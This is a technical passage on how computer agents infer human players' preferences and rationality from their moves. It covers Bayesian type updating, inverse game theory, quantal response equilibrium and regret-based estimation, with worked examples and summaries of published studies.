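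P(a₁, …, a_T | θ) = P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(a_T | s_T, θ).

This formula includes most of the consistency assumption. Each type has one utility function, so the player's preferences must be coherent. The same θ appears in every factor, so the preferences, the decision strategy and β must stay fixed across rounds. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the player's errors are independent. If a player has confused the two buttons, the product counts one mistake as several. The formula does not assume Hannan consistency.

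The assumption is less restrictive than it may sound. A type's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a single type can describe a player who retaliates or one who learns by a fixed rule.

Some programs make no allowance for error. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then ran the same games with several kinds of program. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. The Bayesian programs deleted every possible valuation that a reply contradicted, on the assumption that a player accepts any trade that brings an immediate gain and refuses any other. These programs captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible joint gain, more than the people did, but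 they traded only with copies of themselves.

This rule could fail badly against human players. Suppose someone who values a blue chip at 40 cents refuses to swap it for a green one because the offer looks unfair. The program would delete every value below 50 cents, including the true one, and no later move could restore it. Under the logit rule, 40 cents would only become less probable.

### The sharing game, round by round

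Suppose the agent in the sharing game considers three types, gives each a prior of one third, and assumes that β = 1. The generous type has *w* = 1 and the two selfish types have *w* = 0. Only the forward-looking type counts the bonus.

| Type | Value of Share minus Keep, rounds 1 to 3 | P(Share), rounds 1 to 3 | Value of Share minus Keep, round 4 | P(Share), round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, short-sighted | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.119 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.119 |
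| Generous, short-sighted | 9 − 7 = 2 | 0.881 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 0.881 |
| Selfish, forward-looking | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.881 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.119 |

The player shares in round 1. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.040, 0.294 and 0.294, which add up to 0.627 before rounding. Dividing by that sum gives posteriors of 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468. The next table continues the calculation and includes both possible moves in round 4.

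| Moves so far | Selfish, short-sighted | Generous, short-sighted | Selfish, forward-looking | Predicted probability that the next move is Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.627 |
| Share | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.833 |
| Share, Share | 0.009 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.874 |
| Share, Share, Share | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Share, Share, Share, Keep | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.879 | – |
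| Share, Share, Share, Share | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 | – |

Three Shares almost rule out the selfish, short-sighted type. They don't help distinguish the forward-looking type from the generous type, because both are equally likely to make each of those moves. The agent predicts rounds 2 and 3 with growing confidence but can't predict round 4, which makes round 4 the most informative move of the game. If the player chooses Keep, the probability of the forward-looking type rises to about 0.88 and that of the generous type falls to about 0.12.

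The strength of that Keep as evidence depends on the agent's assumed value of β. With β = 1, the Keep favours the forward-looking type over the generous one by 7.4 to 1. The ratio would be only 1.5 to 1 with β = 0.2, and about 400 to 1 with β = 3. An agent that overestimates β will therefore draw strong conclusions from a move that may have been a mistake.

The even split after three Shares comes entirely from the equal priors, which probably overstate how common generous players are. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 73 students choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another student. Most gave some weight to the other student's payoff, but they typically weighted their own about nine times as heavily, so a player with *w* = 1 would be unusual. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 for the generous type and 0.45 for each selfish type, three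 Shares leave the generous type at 0.18 and the forward-looking selfish type at 0.82. A fourth Share raises the generous type to only 0.62.

### Situations that separate types

The agent can learn a lot about whether a player is generous or forward-looking from a single round without the bonus, but nothing from more rounds with it. For some other pairs of types, no round of the sharing game helps. For instance, a selfish player who wrongly expects a bonus in round 4 always shares with the same probability as the generous type. If the agent adds this player to its list, the ratio of the two types' probabilities will stay at its prior value, however many games they play.

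Changing the rules so that Share gives the computer 1 point instead of 5 would distinguish the generous player from the mistaken one. Share would then be worth 5 to the generous player and Keep would be worth 7, so the generous player would usually keep. The mistaken player, who ignores the computer's points, would still see 8 for Share and 6 for Keep, and would usually share.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) state that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true hypothesis if the prior did not rule it out and no two hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything the learner might observe. Albrecht and colleagues prove that accurate prediction does not require the second condition. If the player has one fixed type and the list includes it with a positive prior, the agent's predictions of future play eventually become accurate, although the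 agent may never learn which type the player has.

In one example, a partner cooperates as long as the agent does. Each time the agent defects, the partner may turn hostile, which means defecting in every later round. There are two types of partner, one that turns hostile with probability 0.1 and a more irritable one that does so with probability 0.5. If the partner turns hostile at the first defection, this favours the more irritable type by 5 to 1, so equal priors become 0.83 for that type and 0.17 for the other. Both types then defect in every round, so the agent predicts each move perfectly but learns nothing more about the partner's type.

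Real games can have the same problem. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot, and estimated which strategies the group used. Their list included always cooperating, copying the partner's last move (*tit-for-tat*), and cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting in every later round (*grim trigger*). All three cooperate until someone defects, so only the rounds after a defection can distinguish them.

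| Partner and communication | Rounds that could distinguish cooperative strategies |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, no chat | 46.5% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 28.5% |
| Chatbot, chat before every round | 16.1% |
| Chatbot, one chat before each game | 15.8% |

One chat before each game raised participants' cooperation with the chatbot from 49 to 84 percent, but it also removed most of the evidence about why they cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos therefore treat their estimates as descriptions of play that fits a strategy, not as evidence of what a participant would have done after a defection. A computer agent faces the same limit when both sides keep cooperating. It can predict that the player will cooperate again, but not how the player would respond to a defection.

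Even when two types differ, some choices separate them better than others. Stanley and colleagues show this for a model that starts with a range of possible weights a person might give to their own and another person's payoffs. A choice between two identical options, such as two that each give both people 3 points, leaves beliefs about the weights unchanged. Choices between very different payoffs change these beliefs most.

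### When the true type is missing

Predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true type is on the list. The agent in the sharing game considers only *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. Suppose the player is short-sighted and has *w* = 0.5. Share and Keep are then both worth 6.5, so under the logit rule the player chooses each with probability 0.5 in every round.

Each Share multiplies the odds of the generous type against the selfish, short-sighted one by 7.4, and each Keep divides them by 7.4, so the agent will not remain undecided. Over 20 games, or 80 rounds, a coin flip each round could easily produce eight more Shares than Keeps, or the reverse. Eight extra Shares would bring the odds to nearly 9 million to 1 in favour of the generous type, and eight extra Keeps to nearly 9 million to 1 against it. As play continues, the agent can go from being nearly certain of one type to being nearly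 certain of the other, although the player's preferences never change.

If the player instead has *w* = 0.6, and so shares with probability 0.599, the agent settles on a wrong answer. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) sets out a theorem that Berk proved in 1966: when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth. Distance here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p·ln(p/q), where *p* is the true probability of each move and *q* is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is 0.26 for the *w* = 1 type, which shares with probability 0.881, and 0.65 for the type that shares with probability 0.119, so the agent becomes almost certain that the player has *w* = 1.

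The closest hypothesis can also depend on which situations come up. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose own actions affect what they observe, and finds that the beliefs they settle on depend on how often they took each action. For example, the equalisers among Andreoni and Miller's students care only about the smaller of the two payoffs. In round 4 of the sharing game, an equaliser prefers Share, which gives the player 4 and the computer 5, to Keep, which gives them 6 and 1, and so looks generous. If Keep gave 4 and 5 and Share gave 2 and 12, the same player would prefer Keep and look selfish. An agent with only *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 on its list could reach either conclusion, depending on which game it plays more often.

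The posterior doesn't reveal any of this, because it only compares the types on the list with one another. Albrecht and colleagues write that such probabilities "are no measure of truth". To check whether the most probable type predicts the player well, the agent has to compare that type's predictions with the player's actual moves. If the agent is sure that *w* = 1, it expects about 88 Shares in 100 rounds. A player with *w* = 0.6 will share about 60 times, more than eight standard deviations below that. Albrecht and colleagues use this kind of comparison in a statistical test that runs during play. The agent simulates moves from its hypothesis, scores the simulated and observed moves in the same way, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. It can then try another list or fall back on a cautious default.

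A longer list also helps. An agent can consider every value of *w* on a fine grid instead of only two values, and Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, place a probability distribution over the whole space of reward functions. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of preferences. Stanley and colleagues use a grid of 21 by 21 points for two preferences, but an equally fine grid for seven would have 1.8 billion points. For larger models they replace the grid with a sample of weighted points, which gave nearly the same results in their simulations. Even a fine grid for *w* would leave out the equalisers.

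The list also fails to describe a player who changes type. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the player switches between them at random. Once the player has made both moves, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so every product is zero and step 3 of the procedure would divide by zero. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the likelihoods of successive moves instead of multiplying them. Addition recovers the mixture in this example, but it can fail when the player is stable. If the player always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "A half the time", multiplication leads to certainty about "always A", while addition keeps giving it a probability of two thirds and the other type one third. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how stable the agent expects the player to be.

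### Two early systems that played against people

Gal and colleagues' trading program (2004) shows how much the number of types on the list can matter. The researchers did not know each responder's type, so they alternated between two calculations. They first gave each type a provisional weight and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each response came from each type. They then adjusted the weights, counting every response towards a type in proportion to that probability, and repeated the process.

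| What the responder cares about | Weight with one type | Weight for the first of two types (36% of responders) | Weight for the second of two types (63%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | 7.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Joint gain | 5.42 | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Lead in the final scores | 0.40 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| Lead in gains from the trade | 4.00 | 0.46 | 3.30 |

With one type, the model described a competitive person who cared most about their own gain. With two types, both cared most about the joint gain but differed in which kind of lead they wanted. A third type received almost no probability. The researchers chose the starting weights for the two types by hand, so different weights might have led to different types.

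To see how the program then chose a proposal, suppose it has 75 points without a deal. A trade that would bring 180 points, with an acceptance probability of 0.6, is worth 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 75 = 138. One that would bring only 170, with a probability of 0.9, is worth 160.5, so the program proposes the less greedy trade. (The probabilities are only for illustration.)

The test subjects were ten new people, who accepted 16 of the program's 21 proposals and 16 of the 17 that human proposers made. The humans made no offer in the other four rounds. The program scored higher partly because it requested more, including favours like the one that took a responder from 170 points down to 150. The new responders agreed to such trades every time, although the training data contained only one case in which a responder had done so.

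However, the program never learned about an individual. It used the same proportions of the two types for every responder and treated two responses from one person as coming from different people. Gal and colleagues planned to link each person's responses in later work, which would have introduced the assumption of stability.

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that updated its beliefs about each opponent during play. The computer hid a treasure on the left or right, and the human dug on one side, winning a coin if the sides matched and losing one if they didn't. If either player chooses at random with equal probabilities, neither can expect to gain. A program can therefore win only by finding patterns in the human's choices. Claude Shannon used this idea in a "mind-reading machine" in 1953, and a similar machine by D. W. Hagelbarger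 won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53 percent.

Tian and colleagues described the patterns as levels of reasoning. A level-0 human digs where the treasure was last time. A level-1 human expects the computer to avoid the side where they last dug, and digs on the other side. A level-2 human digs where the treasure was not last time, a level-3 human digs where they dug last time, and level 4 is the same as level 0. The model assumed that people follow their current level 95 percent of the time but may change level after every round. It treated the rule for changing levels as stable, and this rule depended on whether the human had just won or lost. The program considered 2,500 combinations of four levels and five possible values for each of four switching probabilities, and updated the probability of each combination after every round.

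Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing how either worked. The Bayesian program beat 27 of the 30, while the random one roughly broke even. This is good evidence that people's choices follow patterns that a program can learn within 150 rounds, but weaker evidence that people reason in levels. With only two sides to choose from, some levels always lead to the same move. After a win, for example, levels 0 and 3 both stay on the same side and levels 1 and 2 both switch. The program may have learned only how often each person stays or switches, and Tian and colleagues did not compare it with a program that counted such habits directly.

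Gal and colleagues inferred people's preferences but assumed how people decide, while Tian and colleagues inferred how people decide but assumed that they want to win.

### What newer work has added

Researchers can now track an individual's preferences along a continuous range. Stanley and colleagues tested their model on 945 simulated pairs, each with one program that chose between payoffs and another that tried to learn its preferences. After 24 choices, the correlation between the true and estimated weights on the other player's payoff was 0.89. The correlation was lower when the choosing program chose more randomly, as expected at a low β.

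They also tested how people make such inferences. Each of 83 participants watched four programmed characters choose between payoffs, then predicted their later choices. The continuous model fitted these predictions much better than any of more than 15,000 models that used a short list of types. People apparently do not sort others into a few kinds, at least when they see many choices. A human player may well judge a computer agent's preferences in the same gradual way, though this doesn't settle which method the agent should use.

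A program can also ask a player about their preferences. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiation program built on a language model that does this early on and then checks its estimates against the partner's behaviour. An answer can distinguish types of player that make identical moves, although a negotiator may have reason to lie. If the answer is unclear, the program assumes that the partner's preferences are the opposite of its own, which is a very strong prior.

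Researchers have also begun to list the possible types for language models in words. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), the prompt lists rock-paper-scissors strategies, and the model has to name each player's strategy and state its confidence. A prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an opponent who plays A with probability 0.28 or 0.63, depending on type. Bayes' rule then gives an exact standard for the model's beliefs, since each A should multiply the odds of the 0.63 type by 2.25 and each B should roughly halve them.

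Few programs estimate a person's preferences and decision strategy together during play. *The Morality Game* (2026), an online platform for experiments on cooperation, has bots with adjustable settings for selfishness, generosity, envy, guilt, depth of reasoning and patience. As of 2026, its developers listed a planned feature that would let the bots infer the same quantities for human participants in real time.

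## Recovering preferences from equilibrium play or low regret

Bayesian updating needs a list of types, but a computer agent can do without one by treating each move as a constraint on the player's utility function. The agent assumes that the player did well by their own standards, so it rules out every utility function under which the player did badly and keeps the rest. Many methods in inverse game theory start from this idea.

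### From moves to inequalities

Suppose the sharing game has no bonus, so that every round is like round 4. Share is then worth 4 + 5*w* to the human and Keep is worth 6 + *w*. If the human always makes the best move, a Share implies

4 + 5*w* ≥ 6 + *w*, and therefore *w* ≥ 0.5.

A Keep implies *w* ≤ 0.5, so after three Shares and one Keep, the only value left is 0.5, at which the human is indifferent between the moves. Perfect play is too strong an assumption, because one Share and 99 Keeps would also give 0.5, even though a selfish player who made one mistake seems far more likely.

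A weaker assumption is that the player's average regret is at most some small number ε. After three Shares and one Keep, there are two fixed alternatives to compare with the actual play:

- Sharing in all four rounds would have changed only the round with the Keep. The average gain would have been (4*w* − 2)/4 = *w* − 0.5 per round.
- Keeping in all four rounds would have changed the other three. The average gain would have been 3(2 − 4*w*)/4 = 1.5 − 3*w* per round.

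Neither gain can exceed ε, so

0.5 − ε/3 ≤ *w* ≤ 0.5 + ε.

With ε = 0.3, for example, *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The range extends further upwards because only one of the moves would be bad for a very generous player, while three would be bad for a selfish one. *w* = 1 fits the record once the agent tolerates a regret of 0.5 points per round, while *w* = 0 fits only at 1.5. The agent can't tell from the moves how much regret to tolerate, so it gets a different set of preferences for each ε.

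### The all-zero utility

These inequalities assume that the human wants points. Suppose instead that the human's utility is *a* times their own points plus *b* times the computer's. A Share then implies only that *b* ≥ *a*/2. This holds for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, but also for *a* = *b* = 0, which describes someone who doesn't care about either score. It even holds for *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, which describes someone who wants to lose points.

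The all-zero solution that Ng and Russell found for single agents is also a problem in games. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if all payoffs are zero. More data can't rule out this solution, so the agent has to exclude it by assumption. The sharing game's formula does this by setting *a* = 1, which also excludes people who want to lose points. That is reasonable for most players, but it would mislead the agent about the father who lets his daughter win at draughts.

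### Players who respond to each other

In most games, unlike the sharing game, a player's result also depends on the others' moves, so the observer needs to know what each player expected the others to do. The observer usually assumes an equilibrium, in which each player's expectations match how the others behave, and can then infer those expectations from the recorded moves.

Suppose two hunters play the stag hunt many times. On 50 percent of days both hunt the stag, on 30 percent both hunt hares, on 10 percent only the first hunts the stag, and on 10 percent only the second does. Let *s* be the value of a share in the stag and *h* the value of a hare, with catching nothing worth 0. When the first hunter hunts the stag, the partner does too 5/6 of the time, so if the stag is the better choice, (5/6)*s* ≥ *h*. When the first hunter hunts hares, the partner hunts the stag 1/4 of the time,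 so if hares are the better choice, *h* ≥ (1/4)*s*. Together, these conditions mean that a share in the stag is worth between 1.2 and 4 times as much as a hare.

The hunters' moves go together more often than chance would produce, perhaps because both see the same tracks in the morning. A pattern of this kind is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player could gain by replacing one of their moves with another whenever they would have made it. Write p(*a*, *b*) for how often a player makes move *a* while the others make moves *b*. The condition for every alternative move *a*′ is

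Σ_b p(*a*, *b*) · [u(*a*, *b*) − u(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

Game theorists usually know the utilities *u* and look for frequencies *p* that satisfy these conditions. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) start from the frequencies and look for the utilities. Either way, the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so they can be solved by *linear programming*, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The conditions describe all the valid utilities, and the user can add a criterion for picking one.

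Utilities are hard to recover because there are so many unknowns. Ten players with two moves each can produce 1,024 outcomes, and a utility function needs a value for every one. But if each player's result depends only on their own move and those of two neighbours, eight values are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that when the observer knows this structure, the time needed to find valid utilities grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Their proof covers traffic networks, shared machines and several other families of games. It also covers records from several related games, such as the same drivers on days when different roads are closed, and each new game can further narrow the set of valid utilities. If the observer also has to work out who affects whom, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A computer agent that plays against one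 person under known rules does not have to work this out.

To exclude the all-zero utility, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the values to add up to 1. In some games this still allows a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, which explains any behaviour equally well. To avoid this, they suggest choosing non-negative values with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly numbers are spread. That can't work, because equal values have the greatest entropy. It would be safer to require that at least one change of move makes a difference to the player, a condition they use elsewhere in the paper.

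### Prediction without choosing a single utility function

An agent that has to predict the next move needs more than a set of possible utilities. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, found a way to make predictions without first selecting one utility function from the set. Their method, *inverse correlated equilibrium*, has four steps:

1. Describe each outcome by features that matter to the players, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use. Assume that utility is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.
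2. List the ways a player could deviate, such as taking the bridge whenever they would have taken the tunnel. For each deviation, calculate how much it would have changed every feature on average.
3. Accept a predicted pattern of play only if it would leave the players with no more regret than the observed pattern, *whatever the weights are*.
4. Among the acceptable patterns, choose the one with the greatest entropy, so that the prediction adds as little as possible to what the data and the regret condition require.

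Waugh and colleagues prove that step 3 is equivalent to a finite list of linear conditions, even though it covers infinitely many sets of weights. For each deviation, the average changes in the features that it would cause under the predicted pattern must equal a weighted average of the changes that deviations would have caused in the observed play. The all-zero utility causes no problem here, because every pattern has zero regret under it and so passes the test.

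The resulting prediction has the form

P(outcome) ∝ exp(−Σ_f r_f(outcome; θ_f)),

where r_f is what the player would gain from deviation *f* at that outcome, using the weights θ_f. Outcomes at which players could gain a lot by deviating become exponentially less likely. The weights θ_f work like preferences, but the method fits a separate set for every deviation, so they don't amount to a single utility function for a player.

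Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in a longer version of *Computational Rationalization*, tested the method on three sets of data. In a simulated rush hour, seven drivers each chose one of four routes, which gives more than 16,000 outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting outcomes needed about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The method also predicted traffic better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, after the researchers added a road, added a driver, made fuel more important or slowed the main roads.

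In the second test, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that paid less the more of them entered. Given only the expected payoffs, inverse correlated equilibrium predicted the students' choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. Adding summaries of recent rounds improved both methods and narrowed the gap, and logistic regression was then ahead when there was little data. Much of the students' behaviour apparently depended on what had just happened, which a fixed equilibrium leaves out.

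The third test covered 15 years of decisions by six hotel chains to open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Inverse correlated equilibrium reduced the prediction error by 6.3 percent compared with a model that used only the overall frequencies. A method that treated each chain as a separate decision-maker reduced it by 4.3 percent, and logistic regression by 2.6 percent. All three predicted about equally well whether any chain would act, but inverse correlated equilibrium better predicted which one would.

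These are good results for prediction, especially from small samples. But nobody knows what the students or the hotel chains wanted, so neither test can show whether a method recovers real players' preferences.

### Bidders' values from low regret

An equilibrium requires players to have settled on their strategies. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that players have low regret, which they can reach while still changing their moves. They study the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. An advertiser bids an amount per click and pays only when someone clicks. The search engine sees the bids but not the value *v* that the advertiser places on a click.

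The advertiser's utility is *v* times the number of clicks, minus the cost. For any other fixed bid, the observer can calculate from the record how many more clicks it would have brought (ΔQ) and how much more it would have cost (ΔC). A regret of at most ε then means that

*v* · ΔQ − ΔC ≤ ε.

Suppose the advertiser passed up a higher bid that would have brought 10 more clicks for $30 more. A click is then worth at most 3 + ε/10 dollars. If a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $20, a click is worth at least 2 − ε/10 dollars. Each alternative bid excludes some pairs of *v* and ε. Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining pairs the *rationalizable set* and prove that it is convex (it has no gaps or dents). To compute it, they need only one curve, which they can estimate from the auction data. The range for *w* in the sharing game is the same kind of set, but with only two alternatives.

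They applied the method to auction data from Microsoft. Typical advertisers bid well below their estimated value, commonly by as much as 40 percent. The estimated regret was close to zero for some of each advertiser's listings but well above zero for most, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertiser was still learning how to bid. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) adds that the shape of the set depends on how the bidder learns, so the shape may also help identify the learning method.

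Microsoft's data don't include the advertisers' true values, so Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which they had assigned the values themselves. The 120 participants bid in groups of five for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Each participant received a random value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. The researchers calculated the regret each participant would have had at every possible value from 1 to 60, and took the value with the lowest regret as their estimate. They left out the first half of the auctions to give people time to learn.

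The estimates were at least as accurate as those from methods that assume an equilibrium, even though they relied on a weaker assumption. This makes sense because people never settled into an equilibrium, and even changed their bids more often as time went on.

But the accuracy depended heavily on a participant's assigned value. In the second half, participants with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them. Those with the lowest value lost more than 50 percent because they kept bidding too much. All the methods estimated their values badly. Nisan and Noti suggest that these people were frustrated at getting the worst positions, even though those were the right positions for their values. The values were assigned at random, so the difference can't come from the kind of people who received them.

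The error is easy to understand in the half of the sessions that used a payment rule under which bidding one's true value is always best. A participant who values a click at 21 coins but always bids 35 would have zero regret if a click were worth 35 to them, so the method would report 35. A computer agent would make the same mistake with a player who wants to win more than the points justify, unless it counts winning as one of the player's preferences. Counting it might be right, since an assigned value in coins covers only part of what a participant cares about.

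### The total gain from deviating

Another way to find the best-fitting utilities is to choose the ones that minimize the total amount all the players could gain by deviating. Goktas and colleagues use this approach to extend the efficient methods to games that move through a series of situations. In a test, their method predicted real prices in Spanish electricity markets better than a standard forecasting technique.

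Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, show that the same total is useful when the observed play is only roughly an equilibrium. They simulated 20 firms selling goods in seven markets and added random errors to the firms' decisions. The most common earlier method, which checks whether a small change in each decision would have helped, worked well until the errors reached about 5 percent of the size of the decisions. It then failed abruptly, and when the errors were large, more data made it worse. Adding up the gains from the best possible deviations was much more robust to the errors, and more data improved the results.

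Feik and colleagues warn that a model can predict play perfectly and still have the wrong utilities, because different utilities may lead to the same equilibria in every situation observed. The error matters if the agent is meant to help the player or predict play under new rules.

### Quantal response equilibrium

The inequalities depend little on how often a player makes each move. A player who shares in 75 percent of rounds and one who shares in 99 percent both have zero regret at *w* = 0.5. These frequencies are more informative under the logit choice rule, where the size of a player's preference determines how often they act on it.

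In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player follows the logit rule and correctly anticipates how often the others make each move. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. Write P(*a*) for the probability of a move and U(*a*) for its expected utility, given how the others really play. Dividing the logit formula for one move by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

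log [P(*a*) / P(*a*′)] = β · [U(*a*) − U(*a*′)].

The observer can estimate the left side by counting moves. The right side is linear in the utilities, so each inequality has become a linear equation. If a human shares in 75 percent of rounds without the bonus, the left side is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The right side is β(4*w* − 2). With β = 1, this gives *w* = 0.77, a single value instead of a range.

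A player who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more than one who doesn't. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in games where one player announces a strategy and the other responds. Suppose a computer agent takes the partner's role in the stag hunt and announces that it will hunt the stag. A perfect maximiser always joins in, which shows only that *s* is greater than *h*. A human who follows the logit rule with β = 1 joins in 73 percent of the time, which shows that *s* − *h* = 1. If the agent then announces that it will hunt hares, the same human hunts the stag 27 percent of the time, so *h* = 1 and *s* = 2. To learn this from a perfect maximiser, the agent would have to announce different probabilities of hunting the stag until it found the one at which the maximiser switched.

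Wu and colleagues prove this works in general. If the agent has *m* moves and can observe the exact probabilities of the human's responses, *m* announcements are enough to recover every difference in utility that affects the human's choices, however many moves the human has. With perfectly rational players, earlier methods could need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

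In practice, the agent sees single moves and has to estimate the probabilities. The number of observations it needs is then roughly proportional to

*m* · log(*mn*) / (ρ · ε²),

where *n* is the number of moves open to the human, ρ is the probability of the human's rarest response and ε is the error the agent will accept in the utilities after multiplying them by β. Very rational players hardly ever make their worst moves, so ρ is tiny and learning is slow. Very erratic players respond so weakly to differences in utility that the agent also needs a lot of data. Some noise helps, but only up to a point.

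When Wu and colleagues compared simulated games of different sizes, they used ten million responses for each game. No human player will provide that many, so an agent that plays with people needs either very small games or strong assumptions about what people might care about. Such assumptions helped in simulated security games, where Wu and colleagues' method learned much faster when the researchers specified which few quantities determined the attacker's payoff.

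### The scale ambiguity

These calculations assume that the agent knows β. If it doesn't, it faces a *scale ambiguity*, because doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. From the moves alone, the agent can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake.

In the sharing game, the human's utility is again *a* times their own points plus *b* times the computer's. A human who shares in 75 percent of rounds without the bonus gives the agent one equation:

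β(4*b* − 2*a*) = 1.10.

To get another equation, the agent can again change the rules so that Share gives the computer only 1 point and costs the human 2. If the human still shares in 27 percent of these rounds, the equation is −2β*a* = −1. The solution is β*a* = 0.5 and β*b* = 0.525. The human therefore values a point for the computer 1.05 times as much as their own, but the agent can't determine *a*, *b* or β separately from the moves.

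| How the agent sets the scale | *a* | *b* | β | *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points have a weight of 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Own points have a weight of 2 | 2 | 2.10 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| *a*² + *b*² = 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.05 |

All three rows predict the same play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the convention in the last row. Its method first estimates how often the players make each move and takes the logarithms of the ratios of these frequencies. It then finds the values of the weights times β that come closest to solving all the equations. It rescales these values so that their squares add up to 1, which gives the weights, and the rescaling factor gives β.

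They prove that this yields a unique answer exactly when two conditions hold:

- **The equations contain enough independent information.** The sharing game failed this condition before the rule change, when there was one equation for two weights.
- **The players don't choose all their moves equally often.** If the human shared half the time under both sets of rules, β*a* and β*b* would both be zero, and the agent couldn't tell what the human wanted.

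When the first condition fails, the method gives a set of possible weights instead. When both conditions hold, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed plays, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

Virk and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with ten moves per player, five weights and 10,000 observed plays. They compared it with an earlier method that has to assume a value for the temperature τ = 1/β, whose true value was 2. They measured error as the distance between the true and estimated weights.

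| Method | Assumed temperature | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Inverse Game Theory | none | 0.12 |
| Earlier method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Earlier method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier method | 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weights have a total length of 1, so assuming half the true temperature halves all the weights, which alone produces an error of 0.5, and assuming double the temperature doubles them and produces an error of 1. The relative sizes of the weights stay about as accurate as before. The new method does well without the temperature because it is given the length of the true weights instead. For a human player, an agent has neither value, so it can learn that someone cares about one thing twice as much as another, but not how strongly they care about either.

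The theory also covers only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. That excludes the sharing game and any other game in which a player might be generous. The equations still apply to such games, as the example shows, but the guarantees may not.

The scale ambiguity is easy to miss. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, estimated preferences and rationality together from simulated games of chicken. The average error in the weights was 0.155 with 500 observations, rose to 0.433 with 1,000, and fell to 0.131 with 2,000. They attribute the rise to sampling noise, which matters more when the fitted players are more rational. But the fitted rationality parameter had also gone from 0.5 to 2, and their formula depends only on the product of this parameter and the weights. If that product stayed about the same, the weights would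 have shrunk to a quarter of their size, which would produce an error roughly this large.

### How much depends on the form of the errors

In the model behind the logit rule, each time a player chooses, a random error raises or lowers the apparent value of each move, and the player picks the move that looks best at that moment. The logit rule follows if these errors are independent and all have one specific distribution. The economists Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a deeper objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), where they showed that without such restrictions, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of play in a single game.

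Suppose a human shares in 90 percent of rounds without the bonus. Under the logit rule, this human must prefer sharing. But the human could also be selfish and value Keep 2 points more than Share, if random influences favour Share by more than 2 points in 90 percent of rounds. Both explanations fit the frequencies perfectly. A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence that the estimated preferences are right, because they may depend entirely on the assumption about errors.

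The agent can test that assumption with several games. If it requires the errors to follow the same distribution in all of them, a distribution that explains the play in one game may not fit the play in another. In the version where Share gives the computer only 1 point, a selfish human with these errors would still share 90 percent of the time, because their own points are unchanged, while a generous human who follows the logit rule would mostly keep.

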